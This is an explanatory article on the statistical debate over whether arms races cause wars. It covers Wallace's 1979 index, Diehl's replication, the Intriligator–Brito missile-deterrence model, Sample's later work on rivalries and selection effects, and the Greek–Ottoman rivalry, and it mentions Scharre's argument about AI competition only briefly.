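# Do arms races cause wars? The Wallace–Diehl debate and its use in judging AI competition

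## The question and Wallace's 1979 test

In an arms race, two rival states increase their military power at the same time, faster than normal and in response to each other. Political scientists have long argued over whether such races cause wars, and since the late 1970s they have relied largely on statistics. Michael Wallace made the first systematic count in *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979). He found that confrontations between major powers usually became wars if they followed an arms race and hardly ever did otherwise. The result was so stark that other researchers soon challenged it. The debate has since extended to artificial intelligence (AI). In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), the defence analyst Paul Scharre used the definition in Wallace's article to argue that military competition in AI is not an arms race.

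### Two old expectations

Two expectations about arms races predate the statistics. Huntington (1958), in *Arms Races*, set the Roman proverb "If you want peace, prepare for war" beside the modern saying that arms races inevitably lead to war.

The Roman saying rests on deterrence. A state that arms can do more harm to an attacker. If its rival arms as well, neither can expect to win without heavy losses, and both have more reason to settle their quarrels.

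The modern saying that arms races cause wars assumes that they do so through fear. A government that buys weapons for its own protection cannot prove that it will never attack with them. Its neighbour assumes they are meant for an attack and buys weapons too, which the first government takes as proof of the hostility it already suspected. After some years of this, a quarrel that the two might once have settled by talking looks like the start of an attack.

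Economists still ask whether military spending lowers the risk of conflict by deterring aggression or raises it by provoking arms races. Efraim Benmelech and Joao Monteiro took up this question after the recent rise in military budgets.

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English mathematician and pacifist, put the fearful view of arms races into equations. In his model, one state arms at the rate ky − ax + g, where y is the rival's armaments, x is its own, and g is a constant for its grievances. The rival arms at the rate lx − by + h. The terms ky and lx represent each state's reaction to the other's arms, while ax and by represent the burden of paying for its existing arms. If kl is larger than ab, reaction outweighs burden and the arming accelerates without limit. If kl is smaller, the two states settle at a stable level. The equations describe only arming, so the claim that a runaway race ends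 in war needs separate evidence.

Samuel Huntington, a Harvard political scientist, asked when an arms race leads to war and when it substitutes for it. He listed thirteen races, from the Anglo-French naval race that began in 1840 to the nuclear race between the United States and the Soviet Union. He argued that war was more likely in short races than in long ones, and more likely in quantitative races, where states compete in the number of weapons, than in qualitative ones, where they compete in new or better weapons. In a 1987 reprint of his essay, the editors added that of the twelve races over by then, five had ended in a world war, three had ended in arms control, and four had petered out.

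Five of the twelve arms races on the list ended in war, but the list leaves out rivals who did not race, so it can't show whether that rate is high. Also, four of the five ended in the same war, the Second World War.

### Which cases Wallace counted

Wallace supplied the missing comparison by starting with confrontations and checking whether an arms race had preceded them. His cases were militarized disputes between major powers from 1816 onward, meaning confrontations in which a state threatens, displays or uses military force against another. Many end in a stalemate or with one side backing down. Others escalate, which in this literature means they become wars, and researchers usually set the threshold for war at 1,000 battle deaths.

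Wallace counted each pair of opposing states, or dyad, as one case. A confrontation that set three powers against two therefore made six cases, because each of the three faced each of the two. This gave a total of 99 cases.

Wallace then had to decide whether an arms race had preceded each case. His definition, which Scharre quotes, begins with "simultaneous abnormal rates of growth in the military outlays" of two or more nations. The growth must come from the military competition itself, not from domestic pressures. The states' foreign and defence policies must also depend heavily on each other, and their capabilities must be "roughly comparable". A small state that arms out of fear of a much larger one is therefore not in an arms race with it. Huntington had similarly considered motive, excluding the growth of the United States Navy in the 1880s and 1890s because it had no apparent connection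 with what any other power was doing.

Wallace also put figures on "abnormal". Military spending had historically grown by 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation. In an arms race it grows by more than 10 percent, and sometimes by as much as 20 to 25. With compounding, a budget that grows by 5 percent a year doubles in about fourteen years, compared with about seven years at 10 percent and about three at 25 percent.

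### How the arms race index works

The arms race index combines two states' military spending into a single number for each dispute. Wallace first fitted a curve to each state's spending over time, because raw budgets fluctuate from year to year. Suppose a state spends 100, 104, 118, 121 and 133 in five successive years. Its yearly increases range from about 2.5 percent to about 13.5 percent, perhaps because a large order for ships fell in the third year. A steady growth curve fitted to these figures rises by about 7.5 percent a year, which better reflects the overall trend in the state's spending.

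Wallace took the smoothed growth rate from each curve before the dispute and multiplied the two rates together. If both powers' arms grow at an ordinary 5 percent, the index is 5 × 5 = 25. If both rates double to 10 percent, the index quadruples to 10 × 10 = 100.

Wallace multiplied the two powers' growth rates because he wanted a high score only where both had expanded quickly at the same time. If one power's spending grows by 10 percent and the other's by 2, the index is 20, lower than for the two powers arming at the ordinary pace. Adding the rates would have reversed the ranking, with 12 for the lopsided pair and 10 for the ordinary one. Wallace classed disputes with a high enough score as following an arms race and put them in one column of his table, with the rest in the other.

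The index captures only part of the definition. It detects a mutual military buildup, in which both states arm rapidly at the same time. The choice of cases covers the requirements about comparable strength and entangled policies, since the data include only major powers that had already threatened or used force against each other. Nothing in the test covers the requirement about motive. The product of the growth rates is the same whether the two governments are raising their military budgets in response to each other or to a third state.

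### The result

| | After an arms race | No arms race before | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | 23 | 3 | 26 |
| No war | 5 | 68 | 73 |
| Total | 28 | 71 | 99 |

Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 (82 percent) became wars, compared with 3 of the other 71 (4 percent). The rate of war was therefore about nineteen times as high in disputes that followed an arms race. Arms races also preceded 23 of the 26 wars. Predicting war in every dispute that followed an arms race and peace in all the others would have been right in 91 of the 99 cases, while predicting peace every time would have been right in 73.

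Researchers in this debate mostly use a chi-squared test to check whether the counts in such tables differ from those expected if the two things compared were unrelated. The expected count for each cell is its row total times its column total, divided by the number of cases. Of the 99 disputes, 26 became wars, so if arms races made no difference, about the same share of the 28 disputes that followed a race should have become wars. That gives 26 × 28 / 99, or about 7.4, where Wallace found 23. To get the chi-squared statistic, one squares the difference between the observed and expected counts in each cell, divides by the expected count, and adds the four results.

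| | Observed | Expected | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| War, after a race | 23 | 7.4 | 33.3 |
| War, no race | 3 | 18.6 | 13.1 |
| No war, after a race | 5 | 20.6 | 11.9 |
| No war, no race | 68 | 52.4 | 4.7 |
| Sum | 99 | 99 | 63.0 |

In a table of this shape, chance alone produces a statistic above 3.84 about one time in twenty, and above 10.8 about one time in a thousand. Wallace's statistic is 63, so chance is not a serious explanation, provided the 99 cases are independent of one another.

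That proviso matters somewhat here because counting by dyad turns one large war into several linked cases. The statistic shrinks in proportion to the number of cases, so if the 99 cases held only as much information as 33 independent ones, it would fall to 21. Chance alone would still be very unlikely to produce a value that high, but the actual reduction depends on which cells of the table contain the linked cases.

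Even if the cases were fully independent, a large statistic would be little guide to the strength of the relationship, because it also depends on the number of cases. The same percentages in ten times as many disputes would give 630. Strength has to be judged from the percentages themselves, 82 and 4. The test also can't show which variable affects the other, since swapping the rows and columns leaves the result unchanged. A bitter quarrel over territory could drive two states both to arm and to fight, and the table would look the same as if arming had caused the war. Statisticians call a correlation spurious when a third factor produces both of the things being correlated.

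### What the 82 percent refers to

The 82 percent is the chance of war once two powers that had been racing were already in a militarized dispute, not the chance that an arms race ends in war. In *A Twist of Truth*, James Morrow (1989) pointed out that Wallace's procedure leaves out every race that never produced a serious dispute, and so cannot fully test the idea that races lead to war. It tests a narrower idea, which Morrow named the tinderbox hypothesis, that a race need not cause a war by itself but leaves the two states in a condition where a minor incident is enough to start one.

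The chance that an arms race leads to war can be much lower than the chance that a dispute during one does. For illustration, suppose that each of Wallace's 28 disputes belonged to a different race, and that another 72 races passed without a dispute. War would then have followed 23 of the 100 races, even though it followed 82 percent of the disputes. Huntington's list counts races rather than disputes, and five of its twelve races (about 42 percent) led to war, but the sample is small and he chose the cases himself.

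The missing races matter most for judging the Roman proverb. If arming deters, it should often keep rivals from threatening each other in the first place, and those successes would not appear in a list of disputes. Political scientists call this a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the way cases enter the data is related to the outcome. Wallace's table therefore leaves open the possibility that arms races prevent some confrontations, but it is much harder to reconcile with the idea that they calm a confrontation that has already begun. On the deterrence view, two heavily armed powers in a crisis should have very strong reasons to back down, yet they fought in 23 of the 28 cases.

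### An early warning, perhaps a cause

Wallace claimed less than he might have from his table. He concluded that arms races are, at the very least, an important early warning that a dispute may escalate, and that they "may well play a central role in the escalation process".

Whether arms races cause wars or only warn of them mattered for policy in 1979. The United States and the Soviet Union were completing SALT II, the treaty from the second round of their Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, which limited each side's long-range nuclear missiles and bombers. Americans were arguing over whether to accept it, and Wallace noted that his finding had implications for that debate. If arms races help turn disputes into wars, a treaty that slows the race makes the next superpower crisis less dangerous, but if they are only a symptom of deep hostility, a treaty can slow the race without reducing the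 hostility. Even if arms races do help cause wars, SALT II might not have reduced the danger, because Wallace's index measures growth in total military spending, and a government that accepts a ceiling on missiles can still spend the money on tanks.

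## Criticism from Diehl and from Intriligator and Brito, 1980–1990

Wallace's critics doubted that his index identified real arms races and that his 99 cases were separate events. Erich Weede's three-page comment, *Arms Races and Escalation*, appeared in 1980, the year after Wallace's article, and Michael Altfeld criticized Wallace's measurements in 1983. Morrow credits the two jointly with both objections. Also in 1983, Paul Diehl repeated the test with a different index and a different way of counting, and found no clear relationship. Michael Intriligator and Dagobert Brito used a mathematical model of nuclear war rather than historical cases. In their model, building more missiles could make both sides safer.

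### How a one-sided buildup could count as a race

Wallace described his method but did not publish his index in a form other researchers could reproduce, so they could not check it directly, though they could work out how it would score different pairs of states. Multiplying the two growth rates excludes lopsided pairs when the rates are moderate, but not when one state arms at an extreme pace. If one state's spending grows by 30 percent a year and its rival's by 3.5 percent, the product is 105, slightly more than the 100 for two states that both grow at 10 percent. The rival is not racing, however, because 3.5 percent is below the ordinary rate of 4 to 5 percent.

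The two situations support opposite lessons. A state that arms at 30 percent a year while its rival carries on as usual may be preparing an attack. If war follows, a believer in deterrence would say the rival should have armed too. Under Wallace's index, the same war would count as evidence that arms races are dangerous.

### One war counted many times

Wallace counted wars by dyad, or pair of states, so the two world wars accounted for most of the war entries in his table. He counted a pair even when one of the two states joined a war already under way. For example, the Soviet Union and Japan have their own entry because the Soviet Union attacked Japan in August 1945. By then both states had been fighting other enemies for years, so their recent military spending was largely a result of war and provides little evidence about what causes war.

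To take an invented example, if 18 of Wallace's 23 wars after an arms race were between pairs of countries in the two world wars, counting each world war once would leave 7 wars in 12 disputes, or 58 percent instead of 82. That is still far above the 4 percent for disputes without an arms race, but it is based on only 12 disputes.

Counting each pair of opponents separately has some merit, because some pairs in a general war may have been racing and others not, and a single entry for the whole war hides the difference. But Britain went to war with Germany in August 1914 after German troops had entered Belgium on their way to France, so the Anglo-German and Franco-German entries record two parts of one crisis.

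Wallace replied to Weede in 1980 and to Altfeld in 1983. In between, he published *Armaments and Escalation* (1982). According to Shortt's *Arms Racing, Coercion and War* (2009), Wallace reanalysed his original data for that paper over a three-year horizon. He again found a significant relationship. Later work partly supported him on the world wars. In *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997), Sample found that removing the disputed pairs did not substantially change her own results.

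### Diehl's replication

Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation: A Closer Look*, used records of disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1970 from the Correlates of War Project, which catalogues wars and militarized disputes. He did not split disputes with several participants into pairs, which left him with 86 cases.

Diehl also replaced Wallace's index with a simpler rule. As Shortt describes it, a mutual military buildup required both sides to raise their military spending by an average of at least 8 percent a year over the three years before the dispute. A pair growing at 30 and 3.5 percent fails because each state has to meet the threshold separately. A pair growing at 8 and 8 percent passes, although its product on Wallace's index would be only 64. Diehl's rule therefore requires more balance between the two states than Wallace's index does, but allows slower growth. One weakness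 is that a state also averages 8 percent if its spending jumps by 24 percent in one year and stays level for the next two.

| | After a mutual buildup | No mutual buildup before | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| No war | 9 | 64 | 73 |
| Total | 12 | 74 | 86 |

War followed 3 of the 12 disputes with a buildup (25 percent) and 10 of the 74 without one (13.5 percent). The chi-squared statistic is 1.06, well below the 3.84 that researchers usually require. Some later accounts swap the table's rows and columns, which gives 3 wars after 13 races and 9 wars after 73 other disputes. The statistic is 1.06 either way, so it can't reveal the mistake. Only the first version matches the percentages in Diehl's abstract and the "3 of 12" that Morrow reports.

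Diehl also looked at the nineteenth and twentieth centuries separately, in case arms races had become more dangerous over time, and he took account of one-sided buildups. Neither step revealed a relationship between arms buildups and war.

Diehl stressed in the abstract that almost 77 percent of the wars (10 of 13) came without a mutual buildup. This is weaker evidence against Wallace than it sounds, because 86 percent of all the disputes (74 of 86) also came without one. Disputes with a buildup made up 14 percent of the cases and led to 23 percent of the wars, somewhat more than their share.

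### What three wars can show

Diehl's result is strong evidence against the claim that arms races nearly always turn disputes into wars. If the true rate were 82 percent, finding only 3 wars in 12 disputes would be extraordinarily unlikely. The result is much weaker evidence that arms races make no difference. The 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 5 to 57 percent. At the low end, arms races would make war less likely, and at the high end they would make it about four times as likely.

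If two more of the 12 disputes had escalated, for a total of five, and everything else had stayed the same, the chi-square statistic would have been about 5.7 and Diehl would have found a significant relationship. But even if a mutual buildup doubled the risk of war, from 13.5 to 27 percent, 12 such disputes would produce five or more wars only about one time in five. A study of this size would therefore usually miss an effect large enough to matter to governments.

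The table doesn't support the Roman proverb either. If arming kept the peace once a dispute had begun, war should have been rarer after a buildup, but in Diehl's cases it was nearly twice as common. The difference is too small to rule out chance.

Like Diehl, Mike Horn's 1984 conference paper required both sides to exceed a threshold and did not split disputes into pairs of states, but it measured growth over longer periods. As Morrow reports, at most 9 of 15 six-year races (60 percent) and 6 of 13 twelve-year races (46 percent) ended in war. These rates are much higher than Diehl's, even though the two made similar corrections to Wallace's analysis. One possible reason is that Diehl's three-year window misses races that built up large forces and then slowed before the dispute. With so few races in each test, though, reclassifying two or three could move the rate by 20 points. Morrow concluded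 that the tinderbox hypothesis was partly true, because disputes after an arms race become wars more often than other disputes, but not overwhelmingly so.

### A model of a missile war

None of these tests explained why an arms race might make war less likely. Intriligator and Brito (1984), in *Can Arms Races Lead to the Outbreak of War?*, offered an explanation for two nuclear powers. They deduced it from assumptions about missiles and governments and did not test Wallace's data.

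The model begins with what would happen if war broke out. Brito and Intriligator (1974), in *Uncertainty and the Stability of the Armaments Race*, had set out the equations of an earlier version. Two countries, 1 and 2, have M₁ and M₂ missiles. Country 1's stock falls at the rate

α₁M₁ + α₂β₂f₂M₂

and its casualties rise at the rate

α₂(1 − β₂)v₂M₂

α₁M₁ is the number of missiles that country 1 fires, where α₁ is its rate of fire. Country 2 fires α₂M₂ missiles and aims a share of them, β₂, at country 1's missiles and the rest at its cities. Each missile aimed at missiles destroys f₂ of them, and each one aimed at a city causes v₂ casualties. Each government chooses its targets and rate of fire to get the best outcome for itself. In an enlarged version of the model, Brito and Intriligator proved that an attacker who plans to hit both kinds of target should start with missiles and switch once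 to cities. A first strike therefore targets the enemy's missiles to disarm it, and the threatened retaliation targets cities.

Two conditions follow from this, as Zagare and Kilgour (2000) explain in their summary of the model in *Perfect Deterrence*. State A deters B if it can absorb a first strike and still have enough missiles left to inflict unacceptable casualties on B. State A attacks B if its own first strike would leave B with too few missiles to do the same to A. The two thresholds differ because a government may be unwilling to risk a certain level of casualties without being firmly deterred by it. A state between the two thresholds has no clear reason to attack, but nothing reliably stops it.

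A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the conditions work. Suppose that whichever side strikes first fires all its missiles, that a state deters its rival if it would have at least 100 missiles left after being struck, and that the rival will attack if it expects fewer than 50 in return. The example leaves out the timing of the war.

| Missiles on each side | Missiles destroyed by each attacking missile | Missiles left after a first strike | Result |
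|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | 25 | Each side has reason to attack |
| 150 | 0.5 | 75 | Neither side deters, but neither attacks |
| 300 | 0.5 | 150 | Both sides deter |
| 300 | 0.9 | 30 | Each side has reason to attack |
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 100 | Both sides deter |

If each side has M missiles and each attacking missile destroys an average of f missiles, M(1 − f) survive an attack that uses the attacker's whole stock. Deterrence requires at least 100 survivors, so each side needs at least 100 / (1 − f) missiles, which is 200 when f is 0.5 and 1,000 when f is 0.9. If f reaches 1, perhaps because each missile carries several accurate warheads, no stock is large enough.

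Larger stocks help in this example only if both sides build. Suppose that f is 0.5 and both have 300 missiles, and then A doubles its stock to 600. A's first strike could now destroy all 300 of B's missiles, so B no longer deters A, even though B's own stock has not changed. For mutual deterrence, each side needs at least 100 missiles plus half the number its rival has. On a graph with A's missiles on one axis and B's on the other, the combinations that meet both requirements form a wedge that starts at 200 each and widens as the stocks grow, which Intriligator and Brito call the cone of mutual deterrence.

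Intriligator and Brito call the area near the bottom of the graph the region of initiation, where at least one side can gain by striking first. In the central part of this region, both sides have similarly small stocks of missiles. Each can disarm the other, and neither would have enough left after a strike to retaliate. Each government then has reason to attack simply because it fears that the other is about to. The exception is the corner where neither side has any missiles, so a missile war is impossible.

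### Arming, disarming and better weapons

An arms race is a path across this graph, and whether it leads towards war or peace depends on where it starts and ends. Two states that go from 50 missiles each to 300 leave the region of initiation, cross the grey area and enter the cone. If one builds much faster than the other, the path can end where only the stronger side can deter the other. Disarmament can take states back into the region of initiation. In the example, cutting from 1,000 missiles each to 300 is harmless while f is 0.5, but a further cut to 50 gives each side a reason to attack. States that want to abolish their missiles also have to pass through this region.

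Better weapons can undo the deterrence that larger arsenals provide. When f rises from 0.5 to 0.9, two states with 300 missiles each fall outside the cone, even though neither has built or scrapped any. Missile defences can have a similar effect. If A could shoot down half of the missiles that B fired in return, B would need 200 surviving missiles instead of 100 to deter A, and it would have only 150. Intriligator and Brito concluded that the quantitative race between the United States and the Soviet Union in the 1960s and 1970s had reduced the chance of war and had also provided "insurance against qualitative improvements in weapons". In the example, a state with 2,000 missiles still deters when f is 0.9, because 200 survive.

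Intriligator and Brito reverse Huntington's view that quantitative races are more dangerous than qualitative ones. Zagare and Kilgour trace the disagreement to what each side expects a race to produce. Huntington thought a quantitative race would leave one state stronger than the other, while a qualitative race would keep them roughly equal. Intriligator and Brito worried that a technical advance would let one side disarm the other. Whether a race is quantitative or qualitative matters less than whether each state can still retaliate when it is over.

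### Objections to the model

The model has the most difficulty explaining why the superpowers stayed at peace while they were still outside the cone. By Intriligator and Brito's own reckoning, the United States and the Soviet Union reached it only around 1974, after one period when neither could deter the other and another when only the stronger could. Kugler and Zagare (1990), in *The Long-Term Stability of Deterrence*, ask why no war came. One answer is that the United States was content with the existing order and did not want to attack even when it could have done so safely. That answer is harder to apply to the Soviet Union and China, which were bitter enemies while China's nuclear force was still small. Kugler and Zagare argue that if the Soviet Union was aggressive enough for the United States to need to deter it, the model gives no good reason why it did not attack China, which leaves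 luck as the best explanation.

The difficulty is that the model assumes governments always have a reason to attack and that only the losses they expect hold them back. It can therefore be used to identify when an attack would bring the attacker few losses, but such an attack is likely only if a government wants to make it.

Mayer (1986), in *Arms Races and War Initiation*, challenged the conditions for attack and deterrence, and also the picture of nuclear war. He built two sets of alternative models, and in most of them arms races were unlikely to produce a stable peace. Mutual disarmament to moderate levels did not raise the chance of war and might well lower it, though near-complete disarmament remained hazardous if security meant being able to punish an attacker. In at least one model, mutual deterrence might be impossible at any level of arms, as it is in the simplified example once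 f reaches 1. Mayer also warned that conclusions from such models are too sensitive to their assumptions to guide policy without great care.

In *Mayer's Alternative to the I-B Model*, Intriligator and Brito (1986) accepted that the results of any theoretical model depend on its assumptions. They acknowledged that some of Mayer's changes reversed their conclusions, producing deterrence where they had found a reason to attack, and vice versa. But they argued that all his results still supported their main point. If that point is only that an arms race can lead to war or to peace, they were right, and Mayer could accept it. Their claim that the American and Soviet buildup made war less likely is much stronger. It holds only if their assumptions fit those two countries, and Mayer had shown how easily other assumptions produce different results.

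The model is also narrow in scope. In a version published as a book chapter, Intriligator and Brito (1987) described its subject as two nuclear powers in a bipolar world. Most of the disputes Wallace and Diehl studied involved states without nuclear weapons, often when there were several great powers. The model could therefore be right about nuclear stalemate even if races between non-nuclear states tended to end in war, so it does not conflict with Wallace's figures for the years before 1945.

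In *Arms Races and the Opportunity for Peace*, Bueno de Mesquita and Lalman (1988) modelled conflict as a game in which two governments make a series of decisions, instead of using missile calculations. They too found that an arms race is neither necessary nor sufficient for war or for peace, and that in some circumstances the absence of a race can lead to violence. They explained this by what each government knows about the other. Two rivals that both want to avoid violence are certain to do so if each has complete information, but they may fight if either is unsure what the other intends.

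## From a modest correlation to the question of cause, 1997–2025

By the 1990s, Wallace, Diehl and Horn had each applied a different measure of arms races to a different list of disputes, so it was unclear whether the measures or the lists caused their disagreement. In 1997, the political scientist Susan Sample tested the rival measures on the rival lists. She found a positive and statistically significant link between arming and escalation in every combination, though a much weaker one than Wallace had reported. Scholars then turned to why arms races and wars tend to occur together.

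### Sample's recount

Diehl's three-year measure used the same threshold for every country, 8 percent growth in military spending a year. Horn (1987), in *Arms Races and the International System*, instead required a country's spending before the dispute to grow faster than its own average for 1816 to 1980, and faster in the second half of the run-up than in the first. Horn required this acceleration because, in Richardson's equations, only an accelerating race is unstable.

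The two measures can pick out different races. Suppose two states' spending has grown by 4 percent a year over the long run, then grows by 5 percent a year for three years and 7 percent a year for the next three. This is a race under Horn's measure, because growth is above normal and speeding up, but not under Diehl's, because 7 percent is too slow. If both states' spending instead grows at a steady 12 percent a year, it is a race under Diehl's measure but not under Horn's.

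Horn found only a moderate link with war. More than half of the twelve-year races in his data ended in war, but six-year races had no significant relationship with it. He took this to mean that a long race reflects a lasting conflict of interests, while a short one may reflect a quarrel that soon passes. That interpretation already suggested that the conflict of interests, rather than the weapons, might lead to war.

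One of Sample's tables applies Diehl's measure to all militarized disputes between major powers:

| | After a mutual buildup | No mutual buildup before | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | 14 | 17 | 31 |
| No war | 39 | 187 | 226 |
| Total | 53 | 204 | 257 |

War followed 14 of the 53 disputes with a buildup (26 percent) and 17 of the 204 without one (8 percent). The chi-squared statistic is 13.0. If buildups and war were unrelated, a value at least this large would occur about three times in ten thousand.

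The 26 percent is almost the same as the 25 percent (3 of 12) that Diehl found in 1983. Sample's data included more than four times as many disputes that followed a buildup, which narrows the 95 percent confidence interval from 5–57 percent to about 15–40 percent. The rate for the other disputes is lower in Sample's data than in Diehl's, at 8 percent instead of 13.5 percent.

Sample also found that many of the disputes Wallace and Diehl had recorded as arms races without a war were between countries that went to war with each other within five years. This strengthens the evidence that arms races lead to war, but perhaps not by much. Two states that have just threatened each other are more likely than most to fight in the next five years, whether or not they are arming, so the relevant comparison is with the rate of war in the five years after disputes without an arms race. A longer window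 also gives the world wars more weight. The Rhineland crisis of 1936, for instance, falls within five years of the war that began in 1939.

Even with a clear association, an arms race predicts war poorly. In Sample's table, 39 of the 53 disputes after a buildup (74 percent) ended without a war, and 17 of the 31 wars (55 percent) came without a buildup. If arming caused the whole difference between the escalation rates with a buildup (26 percent) and without one (8 percent), those 53 disputes would have produced about 4 wars instead of 14 had there been no buildups. Arms races would then account for about 10 of the 31 wars, or a third. If something else explains part of the difference, they account for fewer.

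### Direct, indirect or spurious

Diehl and Mark Crescenzi responded in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate* (1998). They wanted researchers to find out whether the link between arms races and war is direct, indirect or spurious, and chose not to prolong the argument over the correlation.

If the link is direct, arming itself makes governments readier to fight once a dispute begins. If it is indirect, the race changes something else, such as each side's ability to deter the other, and that change affects the chance of war. The link is spurious if an enduring rivalry, a long competition between the same two states marked by repeated disputes, leads them both to arm and to fight. Invented figures show how easily a rivalry could do this:

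| | Wars after a race | Wars with no race before |
|---|---|---|
| Disputes between rivals | 15 of 50 (30%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |
| Disputes between other states | 1 of 20 (5%) | 10 of 200 (5%) |
| All disputes | 16 of 70 (23%) | 19 of 230 (8%) |

In this table, an arms race makes no difference to either rivals or other states. The bottom row still looks much like Sample's result because rivals are involved in most of the disputes that follow a race and few of the other disputes.

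A table with only two variables can't show this, so Crescenzi and Diehl called for tests that include more. They also wanted studies that followed states over longer periods, covered minor powers and relied less on military spending data. Sample (1998), in *Furthering the Investigation into the Effects of Arms Buildups*, called their comments generally well reasoned and repeated some of them, but had a few concerns about their suggestions for future research.

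In *Military Buildups, War, and Realpolitik*, published the same year, Sample (1998) compared disputes with and without buildups while also considering whether territory was at stake, how heavy the states' defence burdens were, how power was distributed between them, and whether nuclear weapons were involved. Nioutsikos, Travlos and Daskalopoulou report in a literature review that she later also tested rivalry, and found that before 1946 buildups were associated with escalation independently of rivalry. That counts against the idea that the correlation is entirely spurious, at least for the years before nuclear weapons.

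Even apart from rivalry, the correlation between arms races and war could mislead, because governments may arm when they already expect a war. *Anticipating War?* (Sample 2016) examined this possibility for the "steps-to-war" thesis, which holds that territorial disputes are serious but seldom lead to war unless governments adopt policies, such as arms buildups, that make war more likely. It found that states do anticipate war, but that in wars over continuing territorial conflicts they made their final preparations only after relations had deteriorated over time, as the thesis predicts.

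This order of events makes it less likely that anticipation of war explains everything, since earlier policies could have helped create that expectation, though it doesn't prove that they did. It also exposes a weakness in Diehl's measure, because a three-year window just before a dispute would include final preparations for war.

### Major powers, minor powers and the change after 1945

Almost all of this evidence concerned major powers. *The Outcomes of Military Buildups* (Sample 2002) extended the analysis to disputes involving any state. Mutual buildups raised the chance of escalation between two major powers and between two minor ones, but not between a major power and a minor one. This fits Wallace's requirement that the racing states be comparable in strength. Territorial disputes were much more likely than others to escalate under almost all circumstances.

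The pattern among major powers disappeared after the Second World War, and the patterns for the other kinds of dispute changed substantially. Nuclear weapons are the obvious explanation, because they can make a war ruinous even for the winner. They may not explain the years before about 1974, though, because Intriligator and Brito thought the superpowers did not deter each other until then. Sample argued that no single theory was enough. She combined the objective threats states face, the psychology of the people who judge those threats, and constructivism, the view that shared ideas shape what states want and how they behave. On this account, leaders who had lived through two world wars might have come to see a buildup, or war itself, differently from their predecessors.

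Major powers have hardly fought each other since 1945, so statistical tests have very few wars to draw on. The missing correlation between arms races and war since then could mean that arms races have become harmless, or that nuclear weapons have prevented wars that the races would otherwise have helped to start.

### Disputes that never begin

Sample's counts have the same selection effect as Wallace's, because they leave out any confrontation that an arms race prevented. Suppose rivals in an arms race have 40 disputes over a certain period and 10 become wars, while an equal number of rivals who aren't racing have 200 disputes and 16 become wars. Disputes between the racing rivals are then about three times as likely to escalate to war (25 percent against 8), yet those rivals fight fewer wars because they have far fewer disputes.

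Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, dealt with the selection effect by identifying arms races without reference to disputes. They studied strategic rivals from 1816 to 1993. Researchers classify two states as strategic rivals if they judge that the states' leaders saw each other as enemies. Strategic rivalry can therefore be used to explain why disputes begin, unlike enduring rivalry, which researchers identify largely by repeated disputes.

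Gibler and colleagues found that arms races made both disputes and wars more likely, unlike in the invented example, where racing rivals had fewer disputes. On average, then, the conventional arms races in their data did not keep rivals from confronting each other.

They also used a selection model, which treats the start of a dispute and its escalation as separate but connected processes. In its simplest form, such a model has two conditions:

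A dispute begins if a₀ + a₁R + u > 0

The dispute becomes a war if c₀ + c₁R + v > 0

R is 1 during an arms race and 0 otherwise, so a₁ and c₁ measure how a race affects each stage. u and v stand for everything the researchers have not measured. If hidden hostility makes both disputes and escalation more likely, u and v are correlated, and the model accounts for this. Gibler and colleagues still found that arms races were associated with disputes and wars, and found no sign of deterrence.

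A model like this corrects for how cases become disputes, but not for how states enter an arms race. If two governments begin to arm because their relations have just worsened, R is correlated with u, and the estimated effect of the race will include some of the effect of hostility. Comparing rivals only with other rivals reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because hostility rises and falls within a rivalry. Nioutsikos and colleagues point out that strategic rivalries can be very long. The one between Greece and the Ottoman Empire, later Turkey, ran from 1827 to 1930.

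A 2025 dataset modelled on the work of Gibler and colleagues covers 2,324 confrontations between strategic rivals. It counts a mutual buildup only if the buildup was already under way when the confrontation began. War followed 20 of the 95 confrontations with a buildup (21 percent) and 180 of the 2,229 without one (8 percent). These rates are close to Sample's, but the dataset's creator is still revising the measure of buildups and warns against using it uncritically.

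In the newer figures, arms races could explain an even smaller share of wars. No war followed 75 of the 95 buildups (79 percent), and no buildup preceded 180 of the 200 wars (90 percent). If the 95 confrontations that followed buildups had escalated at the ordinary rate of 8 percent, they would have produced about 8 wars instead of 20. Arms races would therefore account for at most about 12 of the 200 wars, or 6 percent, compared with a third in Sample's table. The share is smaller mainly because buildups preceded only 4 percent of these confrontations, compared with 21 percent of Sample's disputes between major powers. Neither calculation includes wars that grew out of disputes that would not have occurred without an arms race.

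### When in a rivalry states race

In *Just Part of the Game?* (2011), Toby Rider, Michael Findley and Diehl used Diehl's measure to study when arms races occurred within rivalries from 1816 to 2000. Races clustered in the middle and later stages, and they raised the chance of war only in the later stages, when the two states had already been through many disputes.

The result suggests that an arms race raises the risk of war between states that already have a long record of confrontation. Arms races don't seem to be dangerous in all circumstances, since those early in a rivalry did not raise the risk. Nor do they seem to be merely a symptom of rivalry, because late ones added to the risk that late-stage rivals already ran. Hostility could still explain part of the result, as late-stage rivals that race may be on worse terms than those that don't.

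The history of Greece and the Ottoman Empire, later Turkey, shows that arming, rivalry and war can be only loosely connected. Nioutsikos and colleagues looked for years in which both states' military spending grew faster than was normal for that stage of their rivalry. Between 1866 and 1924 the two states had 14 militarized disputes and fought three wars, but the researchers found only one mutual buildup, from 1910 to 1913. The First Balkan War began during that buildup, in 1912, and a crisis over the Aegean islands followed in 1914. The other 12 disputes, including those that led to the wars of 1897 and 1919, were not connected to a mutual buildup. From 1930 to 1956 the two countries had buildups but no disputes. They were no longer rivals, and the buildups were part of the wider European crisis before the Second World War and then of the early Cold War.

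In the current rivalry, which dates from 1957, about half of the disputes began during a mutual buildup, or 70 to 80 percent if buildups are measured by spending per soldier. These shares alone are weak evidence of a link between buildups and disputes, because buildups cover most of the period.

The same history includes a case where arming nearly caused a war. After the Greek navy defeated the Ottoman navy in the First Balkan War, the Ottoman government ordered two dreadnoughts, the most powerful battleships of the day. Greece ordered its own, but they would arrive later. The Greek prime minister, Eleftherios Venizelos, and the chief of staff, Ioannis Metaxas, began seriously exploring a preventive war, one begun to stop a rival from becoming stronger. The First World War broke out first, and Britain confiscated the Ottoman ships.

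Greece feared the dreadnoughts because of a rivalry that had existed for decades, but its leaders considered attacking at that moment because of the delivery dates. If the episode appeared in a statistical table at all, it would count as a race that did not end in war.

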